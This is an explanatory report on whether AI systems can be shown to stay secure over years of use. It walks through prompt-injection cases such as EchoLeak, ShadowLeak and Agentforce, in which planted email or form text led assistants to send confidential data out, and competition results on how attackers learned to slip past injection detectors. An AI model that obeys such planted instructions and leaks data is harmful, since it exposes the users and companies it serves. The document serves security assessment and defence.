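# How far AI systems can be shown to stay secure over years of use

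## What it means for an AI system to stay secure for years

An AI system is secure when it keeps to certain rules even while someone is trying to make it break them. Tests before release can give some assurance that it does so on the day of release, but organisations connect AI systems to their mail, files and customer records and then leave them connected. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about an employee's documents and messages, had 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). A company that takes on such a system for five years needs some reason to think it will still be secure in the fifth. Whether a reason is good enough depends on what "stays secure" means, and people use the phrase for claims of very different strength.

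### Basic terms

A *security property* is something a system must do, or must never do, even when someone is trying to make it fail. "The assistant never sends a confidential message to an outsider" is a security property. A target such as finding the right message nine times in ten is not, because it describes average behaviour with ordinary users.

A *threat model* specifies who the attacker is, what access they have and how much they can spend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A security claim has no definite meaning without a threat model, because a system that resists one attacker may not resist another with more skill and time.

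A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property. In conventional software, it is often a programming mistake, such as a missing check on who is asking for a file, and an engineer can point to the line at fault. Many AI assistants are built on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. The flaw in these assistants may be that the model tends to treat certain wordings as instructions, and there is no line of code to correct.

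Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly in work on AI security. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, for instance a role-play in which the user asks a chatbot to speak as a character without rules. *Prompt injection* is text planted in material the AI reads, such as an email or a web page, that the AI then obeys as an instruction. It works because the planted text and the designer's own instructions reach the model joined together. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, as Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, point out, the attacker is whoever supplied the material, and the user is usually the victim. (They and Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and keep "direct" for instructions that the user types.)

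In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Someone who slips doctored documents into the training data might produce a model that behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears. *Theft of model weights* means copying the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A thief can then run the model without the provider's monitoring and rehearse attacks on it for as long as they like. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber security agencies issued with partners in 2023, add that an attacker may be able to reconstruct what a model does by sending it enough queries.

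### An email assistant and its attacker

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to all its email. The assistant summarises messages, answers employees' questions about them, and drafts and sends replies. For five years it must not send confidential messages to outsiders. The attacker is an outsider who knows roughly how such assistants work and can email it as often as they like, but cannot log in and has no accomplice inside the company. This threat model excludes break-ins at the provider's data centre and bribed employees, so the company could learn nothing about those risks from a record of resisting hostile email, however long.

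Prompt injection is the obvious attack here, and researchers have made it work on a real product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely matches the example. Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved that email along with internal material. The instructions then caused Copilot to write confidential data into its answer in a form that sent the data to the attacker's server, without the employee having to click on anything.

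*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that each step in such a chain can look legitimate on its own, whether it is receiving email, retrieving documents the user is allowed to read, contacting a public web address or returning an answer. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, conclude from EchoLeak and similar cases that assessors must judge the whole system, not only the model's individual answers. "The assistant" in the example therefore means the model together with the software, filters, settings and permissions around it.

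For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built a simulated assistant of this kind and invited the public to attack it. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 attempts to make it send an email its user had not requested. The participants knew which defences they faced but could not see what the assistant wrote. In most levels, they only had to make it send a fixed, harmless message, but one level required them to extract a profit forecast from another email. Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded, but that still came to about 3,000 emails, and one would be enough to harm the company in the example.

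### Four claims in one phrase

A supplier who promises that the email assistant will stay secure for five years could mean any of these:

1. No vulnerability exists. There is no email, however clever, that would make the assistant leak.
2. Nobody will find a vulnerability during the five years, though one may exist.
3. Nobody will exploit a vulnerability, though someone may find one.
4. If a breach happens, the supplier will notice it and repair the cause within a stated time.

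Each claim is weaker than the one above it. If no vulnerability exists, nobody can find one; if nobody finds one, nobody exploits one; and if nobody exploits one, there is no breach to repair. The reverse does not hold, as EchoLeak shows. Aim Security had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. A vulnerability existed and somebody found it, but Microsoft, which rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, reported no known exploitation against customers. The repair came about four months after discovery. Whether that would satisfy a customer depends on the repair time stated in the contract.

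Failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists. In the second phase of the LLMail-Inject competition, the organisers strengthened the defences, and no participant got past the full combination of them where the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. That is a respectable result against informed attackers competing for prize money. But it covers only the emails those participants wrote in five weeks, and a different email might still succeed.

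"No known exploitation" also doesn't mean "no exploitation", because the victim may have no record of an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to a Gmail inbox. A crafted email carried hidden instructions to gather sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have no record of it. A claim that nobody has exploited a flaw in the email assistant is therefore only as reliable as the logs behind it, some of which belong to the supplier.

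A case from early 2026 suggests that a supplier's promise to notice and repair faults needs a separate deadline for each. Copilot Chat drew on emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders that were labelled confidential, although a company rule should have kept such messages out of its reach. Office365ITPros dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's advisory to 3 February. According to The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's alerts, the company began to deploy a patch within three hours of first logging the fault, but on 19 February it was still monitoring the patch's spread to the remaining affected systems. Most of the delay before the patch was therefore in noticing the fault, which took nearly two weeks. No attacker was involved, and DIGIT quotes Microsoft's statement that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised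 to see, so it would not have breached the property in the running example. If an outsider does read a message, the supplier cannot undo that, even if it meets both deadlines.

### Frozen systems and maintained services

The claims also depend on what "the assistant" refers to in the fifth year. It may be a *frozen system*, whose model, code and configuration do not change after release, or a *maintained service*, which its provider keeps monitoring, patching and replacing while customers use it.

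A frozen system does not change, so a test from its first month still describes the system in use in its last. Somebody could in principle prove once and for all that it has no vulnerability of a certain kind. A claim about a maintained service is largely a forecast that an organisation will go on looking for attacks, keep paying the engineers who fix them, and test each new version before customers receive it. Since providers tend to withdraw models after short service lives, the company may run several different ones under the same product name before its five years are up. A promise of repair makes sense only for a maintained service, because repairing a frozen system would change it, and product law is beginning to make parts of that promise a legal duty.

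Microsoft maintains Copilot as a service, which has allowed it to repair known flaws but has not kept new ones from being found. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on Copilot that came to light in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed that July. A copy of Copilot frozen on the day of that discovery would still have the flaw. The attack required the user to click on a link, but six months after the fix, Aim Security had EchoLeak working without a click. Twice in about a year, someone found a vulnerability and Microsoft eventually repaired it, so a customer could have relied on eventual repair but not on nobody finding a vulnerability.

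### How security is lost over time

Sometimes the system itself changes. NCSC and CISA warn that changes to data, models or prompts can alter a system's behaviour, and they advise providers to treat major updates like new versions. Changing the model can make a large difference. After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed stored attack emails against models that had not been part of it. The attacks produced an unauthorised email in 22.8% of cases with GPT-5, set to reason at length, and in 47% with the smaller GPT-5 mini. A company that switched from the first to the second to save money would roughly double its exposure to those attacks, with no visible difference in the inbox. Systems can also change without an update from the provider. Qi and colleagues describe AI systems that update their own memory and search indexes as they work, so an assistant that keeps notes on past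 correspondence gradually becomes different from the one that was tested. Chhabra and colleagues list the poisoning of such memory among the attacks on these systems.

A system can also become insecure without changing itself, because its surroundings change. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Researchers at Noma Security found that instructions planted in a web enquiry form could make an agent send out customer data. A list of trusted web domains should have stopped the data from leaving, but one domain on the unchanged list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce regained the domain and tightened its enforcement of the list. A slower change of this kind is *concept drift*, in which a learned system's inputs become less like its training data. For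 example, if a company opened an office in Brazil, a filter that had learned to spot hostile emails in English would face a growing share of mail in Portuguese.

Finally, a system can become less secure without any change to it or its surroundings, because attackers learn more. LLMail-Inject provides fairly direct evidence of this. The organisers ran the same detectors over the successful injections from both phases, meaning those that had made the assistant call its email tool. The original version of a text classifier, a program that flags suspicious wording, caught 60% of the injections from the first phase and 43% of those from the second. The classifier had not changed, so the injections had become harder for it to detect. An updated version caught 49% of the second-phase injections, which was still worse than the original had done on the first-phase ones. Attackers learn about the defences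 they have met and have some hope of beating, and the effect differed between detectors. A detector that monitors the model's internal activity caught a larger share in the second phase than in the first, and one that uses another language model to judge each email fell only from 99% to 97%.

Attackers' learning differs from both mechanical wear and random failure. Wear changes a machine in ways an inspector can measure, but attackers can learn to defeat an AI system without changing it. A frozen copy of the email assistant would be identical in its first and fifth years and would pass every test it had passed before, even though a method for defeating it might by then be public. Random failures happen regardless of what anyone wants, so engineers can estimate how often they will occur and install a spare. An attacker, however, chooses the input, and can send an email too odd to turn up in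 ordinary correspondence as soon as someone discovers that it works. The same email would also work against the spare and against other companies that run the same assistant in the same way.

Ordinary software bugs are a closer comparison, since a bug also sits unchanged in a program until the right input triggers it. But a user who stumbles on a bug wasn't looking for it and will usually try to avoid it next time, whereas participants in LLMail-Inject were searching for attacks that worked. The teams that eventually beat the language-model judge first failed about 500 times on average, though this varied widely between teams, and the target stayed the same throughout. After the contest, the researchers had a language model distil the successful second-phase attacks into twelve families of technique and write 500 new emails from them. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2,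 both newer than any model in the competition.

Defenders learn too, and between the two phases the organisers used the first round of attacks to build a blocklist against the second. Defenders can apply such lessons only if the system is maintained, whereas attackers can act on what they learn even when it is frozen. A company using a frozen system therefore needs to know how long its margin will last, while one using a maintained service needs to know whether the provider learns fast enough.

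Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Statistics of failure-free operation measure how long a system has run without an observed breach, and measures of attack effort count the hours, money or queries an attacker spends before achieving one. Conventional software has a record covering decades. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of attack if their assumptions hold. Evidence specific to AI comes from attack experiments on models and observations of learned systems in use. Formal assurance connects all this evidence to a stated claim.

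## What a period without failures can prove

A supplier of the email assistant may point out that it has run for two years, or handled a million messages, without anyone seeing it send a confidential one to an outsider. Engineers who assess aircraft controls and reactor protection systems have long had to judge such records, and they have worked out that a clean record alone gives roughly even odds of another clean period of the same length. Greater confidence requires other knowledge about the system.

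### Counting clean trials

Suppose each incoming email is one trial, and *p* is the probability that the assistant leaks something on a given trial. If *p* stays the same and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of getting through *n* emails without a leak is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

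A clean record is compatible with a *p* of zero, but also with a *p* so small that the flaw has not shown itself yet. To find the largest plausible value, statisticians work out how high *p* could be before a clean record became a surprise, and they usually take a surprise to be something with a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result, called the *rule of three*, is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*.

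Suppose the company expects a million outside emails over the five years. A pilot with 30,000 clean emails puts the upper bound on *p* at 1 in 10,000, and at that rate the assistant would leak about 100 times over the five years. For a 95% chance of no leaks, *p* would have to be about 1 in 20 million. Under the rule, bringing the upper bound that low requires 60 million clean trials, which is sixty times the number of emails the company expects.

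*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% figure means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor must start with a belief about the failure rate and revise it using the record.

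### From emails to years

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes such a calculation for time instead of trials. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate λ, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The assessor doesn't know λ and starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible. The system then runs for *t*₀ years without failing.

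Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says to multiply the prior by the probability of what happened. Here that is e^(−λ*t*₀), since the prior is flat. Scaled so that the total comes to 1, the revised belief about λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the clean run. The chance of surviving *t* more years is the survival probability averaged over that belief:

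∫ *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) × e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards. Five clean years therefore give 5/(5 + 5), or even odds, for another five. For 95% confidence in three more years, *t*₀/(*t*₀ + 3) must equal 0.95, which makes *t*₀ 57 years.

| Clean years so far | Chance of 3 more | Chance of 5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
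| 20 | 87% | 80% |
| 57 | 95% | 92% |
| 95 | 97% | 95% |

No AI assistant has been in service for close to 57 years. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is "rather unrealistic", and a buyer may find it far too pessimistic, because it treats a rate between 100 and 101 failures a year as just as likely as one between zero and 1. They therefore also worked out what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a short test. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without failure, and the assessor wants to claim a 50% chance that it will survive a million hours (about 114 years). They give two priors that support this claim. Before any testing, one already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting the million hours and the other gives it 49.9%, so the six weeks without failure add at most 4.2 percentage points. In both examples,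 nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, which needs its own justification.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Civil aviation regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli took a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure. Testing a single copy of the system would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

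An email assistant is easier to test than flight software in one respect, because emails arrive slowly enough for tests to run faster than real use. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up its tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about sixteen months. At that speed, the 60 million trials above would take about ten weeks. Language models are usually slower, but a supplier can run many copies at once.

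Somebody still has to supply 60 million realistic emails and decide, for each reply, whether it gave away anything confidential. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which revisits the two researchers' earlier work after twenty years, notes that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of telling a right answer from a wrong one. If a checker misses one leak in every hundred thousand replies, no number of clean results can show that leaks are rarer than that.

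Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but progress slows over time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) followed the testing of a command and control system in which engineers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time, less than a fourfold increase. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold over the same period, from 6,380 units to 74,364. Progress slows because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

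A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. If an update could have changed the assistant's behaviour in any respect, only the clean months since that update count in full. A service updated every six months would therefore never have more than six such months. After six clean months, the formula gives a 9% chance that the next five years will also be clean.

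A supplier's success with earlier products might make up for a new system's short record. Littlewood and Strigini treated each of a developer's earlier products as a trial of its development method. If all *n* succeeded, and the assessor had no view of the method beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a supplier's last four assistants all lasted five years without a breach, the probability that its next one will too is 5/6, or 83%, provided that it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar software products are, and a change of underlying model makes the comparison even harder.

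In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that how reliable software can be shown to be depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the buyer can afford. A simple protection system may support a much stronger claim than a sprawling one. They were rejecting the view, sometimes attributed to the 1993 paper, that nobody can verify software beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 *demands* (occasions on which the system has to act). They upheld the paper's main conclusion, though, and observed that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of a reactor then proposed for Britain needed a failure probability a hundred times lower than one from twenty years before. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its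 most demanding level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise hold that testing alone is insufficient for AI.

### Doubt about the claim itself

Their other change of emphasis in 2011 was to give more weight to doubt about whether a claim is correct in the first place. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrated this with invented figures for new airliners. Suppose 90% of properly certified models have an accident on no more than one flight in 10 million, but the certifiers were wrong about the other 10%, which crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger on a newly certified model, with no other information, faces a risk of

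0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in a thousand. The excellent figure for the good models has almost no effect on the result. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong, so a supplier who promises one leak in 10 million emails should expect the buyer to ask how often such promises have failed.

Operation without failures helps here, because the longer it lasts, the less likely it is that the system is one of the bad cases. An aircraft model that crashes once in a hundred flights has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 without an accident. On Strigini's figures, 500 uneventful flights would reduce the passenger's risk from one in a thousand to about seven in a million. He also recommends "backup" claims, which limit the damage if the main claim is false. For the email assistant, a backup claim might be that a separate rule on the mail server stops most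 messages marked confidential, even if a planted instruction takes control of the model. Such a claim reduces the risk at the start of service and matters less as the record without failures grows.

The quick improvement depends on the bad models crashing very often. If they crashed once in 10,000 flights, 500 clean flights would barely distinguish them from the good ones. An assessor seldom knows how high the failure rate is in the bad cases, so one method from the reliability literature assumes the worst case.

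### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could defend one in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which lets the assessor state only what the evidence can justify. This might be a single statement, such as "I am 75% confident that the assistant leaks on no more than one email in 100,000". Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the test, and the assessor reports that conclusion.

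Let θ be the prior confidence (here 75%), ε the target the developers aimed at (1 in 100,000) and *b* the weaker bound the buyer actually requires (say 1 in 10,000). With a clean test, the worst prior turns out to put all its weight on two points. Every good system sits exactly at ε, so that it is no better than the assessor claimed. Every other system sits at *b*, just bad enough to miss the requirement and otherwise as likely as possible to pass the test unnoticed. After *n* clean trials, the lowest justifiable confidence that the failure probability is below *b* is

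θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

With these numbers, confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 trials without a failure. An assessor who began only 10% confident would need about 57,000. The rule of three gives 30,000 for the same bound, although its 95% is the other kind that Zhao and colleagues distinguish. Prior evidence can thus save a good deal of testing, but an assessor who admits that the evidence is weak will need much more.

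All of this assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts this. In its model, a failure may make a failure on the next trial more or less likely, and the assessor states how probable each kind of dependence is. With the same 75% confidence and the same two bounds as above, tests without failures at first raised the assessor's confidence but eventually lowered it. Any belief in positive dependence, where similar results cluster, was enough to cause this fall.

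A long run without failures can count against a system because it may be a sign of flawed testing, just as a teacher begins to doubt the tests when a pupil scores full marks on a hundred in a row. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are unrepresentatively easy and checkers that overlook failures, and as the run lengthens, these explanations become more likely relative to the hypothesis that the system is very good but not perfect. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures gave more confidence than a spotless one.

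Salako and Zhao found an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults. If the assessor has some confidence that the system is faultless, a long period without failures can no longer undermine the claim, because a faultless system would produce that record. Confidence then rises to a limit. An assessor who is 70% confident that there are no faults and 10% confident in positive dependence would level off at about 87.5%, and would need another kind of evidence to go higher. They apply this result to reactor protection software but not to self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning and so cannot be expected to be faultless. An assistant built on a language model cannot be expected to be faultless either.

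### Extensions to forecasts, records and updates

A company usually cares more about whether the next few years will pass without a failure than about the failure probability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest justifiable probability that, after *k* demands without failure, the next *m* will also be free of failures. If an assessor is 75% sure that the assistant has no flaw, the worst case before any operation is a 75% chance of five clean years. After five clean years with a steady flow of email, the formula gives 93% for the next five. An assessor who began 50% sure would reach 83%, and one who began 10% sure would reach 48%, which is about what the flat prior gives.

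The 93% is higher than the earlier even odds entirely because of the 75% belief that no email could make the assistant leak, which a supplier of a language-model assistant would have trouble defending. The two researchers also warn that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. The prior that is most pessimistic about the failure probability is not the one that is most pessimistic about the next five years, so an assessor who uses the first to answer the second question may be too optimistic without noticing.

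An assessment also depends on how the log records failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the log records only that a failure occurred and not which kind. A mail filter can fail in the same two ways, so an assessor needs to know whether a log entry reading "filter error" means a delayed newsletter or a leaked contract.

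Other extensions deal with systems that change. Zhao and colleagues model the failure rates before and after an update together, so an assessor with good reason to think the new version is no worse can count some of the old version's record toward it. A cheaper replacement could be much worse, since Abdelnabi and colleagues' replayed attacks succeeded about twice as often on a smaller model as on a larger one from the same family. Salako and Muhammad also describe work on staged deployment, in which a system starts with little exposure and receives more as its clean record grows. A company could start by giving the assistant only a few mailboxes, which keeps the early risk small because little is at stake. This is probably the most practical use of a short record.

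### Many customers and one flaw

Suppliers can reply to the demand for 57 clean years that a thousand companies use the assistant, so one calendar year yields 1,000 years of experience. On that count, the formula gives a given company a 99.5% chance of five more clean years.

This reply is sound for some kinds of failure. Fatal accidents in the United States occur about once in 100 million miles of human driving. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatality to support a claim that it is as safe. A fleet can cover that distance, though no single car could. Its cars meet different roads, weather and pedestrians, so each mile is close to a fresh trial of the same software. Zhao and colleagues accept that treating miles as independent is a workable approximation for many purposes. An email assistant's random errors, such as picking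 the wrong recipient from two similar names, could be counted across customers in the same way.

A hidden flaw that somebody has to discover is different, because every copy of the assistant has it. None fails until someone finds an email that triggers the flaw, and from that day all of them are exposed. A year in which nobody used such an email against the thousand companies therefore counts as one year of observation, not 1,000. With *t*₀ at one year, the formula gives a 17% chance of another five years without a failure. The true figure may differ, since a popular product also attracts more people who look for flaws, but the 99.5% has no basis. In the case of EchoLeak, customers had no known breach during the months in which a working attack existed.

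Less extreme overlap also reduces the count. If a thousand companies receive the same newsletters and the same invoices from the same software, a million emails may amount to only a few thousand distinct trials.

Using different products instead of copies should help, but less than one would hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to be hard for the next, even if the programmers did not copy from each other.

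Whether failures are independent matters for any design that puts two safeguards in a row. If a filter on incoming mail and a filter on outgoing mail each miss one attack in a thousand, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli show how a test without failures can reinforce a false assumption of independence. In their example, each of two versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if they failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the tester would go on believing a rate that is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

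### Forecasting from near misses

The methods described so far record only whether each trial failed. Testing a language model can provide more information, because the model chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same input. An email that the assistant handles safely in one trial might cause a leak once in 10,000 repetitions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures that a small test has not produced.

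One forecasting method measures the probability that each test input makes the model show the unwanted behaviour, called the *elicitation probability*. It then uses only the inputs with the highest probabilities to study how the maximum rises as the number of inputs grows. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study floods, suggests that this rise should follow a regular pattern. In this method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs is multiplied by ten.

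Suppose the worst of 100 hostile emails has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of causing a leak, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in emails, the worst of 10,000 will succeed with probability 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about one time in ten. The method can therefore forecast a leak even when the test produced none. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 trials without a leak, would give only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the leak rate. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual inputs can distort it.

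The tests of the method mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, put to several Claude models. Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from average behaviour.

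Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and searched them for telltale words. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These results get more out of a small test than a bare count of failures does. But a factor of ten is a wide margin when the buyer wants no leaks, and the largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was a thousand times the size of the test, while providers handle billions of requests. The forecasts also cover a number of requests, not a number of years. To turn one into a five-year claim, the company would have to know how many hostile emails will arrive and assume that they come from the same source as those in the test. Jones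 and colleagues made this assumption throughout. They simulated adversaries who did not adapt to the model, and left the effect of a change in the requests to later work. They suggest building tests from real past usage or a small trial release, but note that even this does not cover changes over time.

### Whether next year's email will resemble last year's

Every calculation in this section assumes that future demands resemble past ones, which allows *p* or λ to stay constant. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic prior the evidence permits, but the assessor still has to specify how past and future are related, and that relation may no longer hold after an update or in a new market. Littlewood and Strigini described the reliability models of 1993 as "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation". They also pointed out that the same operating system can be much more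 reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

A company can partly check the assumption for ordinary email. It can compare this month's languages, senders and attachments with last year's, and retest the assistant when they differ significantly. The assumption is harder to check for hostile email, because an attacker chooses what to send and has good reason to choose something the record does not contain. The company may learn a good deal about the sixth year's customer enquiries and invoices from the previous five years', but almost nothing about an email that somebody has spent a month writing to defeat the assistant.

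## Measuring security by the effort an attack takes

Two years without a leak is good evidence that a system is secure if skilled people spent thousands of hours trying to cause one, but little evidence if nobody tried. Because elapsed time doesn't show how hard anyone tried, some researchers have measured security by the effort an attacker needs to cause a breach. A supplier can test this in advance by paying people to attack the system, but a claim that the system will stay secure for five years also requires an estimate of how hard real attackers will try.

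### From time to effort

The Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard of 1985, ranked computer systems by the safeguards in their design. Such safeguards probably help, but a rank gave no probability of resisting attack, and nobody could be sure that a higher-ranked system was safer in use. Starting from this weakness, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure security in use, as engineers measured reliability, for example by a rate of failures. They treated a breach as the counterpart of a failure and a vulnerability as the counterpart of a fault.

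Time was the hardest part of the analogy with reliability. There, time stands for the load on a system, because a program that runs twice as long receives roughly twice as many inputs and has twice the opportunity to fail. But in security, even a weak system can run indefinitely without a deliberate breach if nobody attacks it. An attacker may also do much of the work elsewhere, for example by rehearsing for months on another copy of the email assistant before sending the company's copy a single email. A bribe takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

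Littlewood and colleagues proposed effort as the replacement, meaning some combination of money, working time, skill and experience. If *E* is the effort spent before the next breach, the *security function*

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack costing *e*. With effort in hours of skilled work, *R*(500) = 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that 500 hours of attack produce no leak from the assistant. The function covers only the first breach through a given vulnerability, since an attacker can often repeat a working attack for almost nothing.

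A company that wants to know how many years a system will stay secure needs to estimate both how likely a given amount of effort is to cause a breach and how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues dealt only with the first, which they regarded as a property of the system. The second depends on who wants the company's secrets. The company may know more about that than its supplier does, especially if it is about to negotiate a merger.

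### Whether each hour is as dangerous as the last

The simplest security function is the exponential curve that reliability engineers use for survival over time, *R*(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*), where λ is the number of breaches per hour of effort. On this curve, an attacker who has failed for 400 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that the effort needed for a breach follows an exponential distribution. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate should fall as they run out of good ones. They also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel. An owner who faces a long series of attackers, each making a brief attempt, might also see a nearly exponential distribution even if no single attacker's effort follows one.

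It is also unclear how to add up the effort of different people. If attackers are alike and succeed independently, a hundred people who spend ten hours each are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 hours. But the hundred people may all try the same obvious ideas, while the person working alone has time to learn how the system works. Littlewood and colleagues left these questions to experiment and suggested inviting "tame" attackers to break into a designated system.

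Trials began almost at once, with a pilot reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on how to measure the effort attackers put in and what they gain. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to describe how an attack progresses. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), outlined the design of one of these experiments, in which the researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously.

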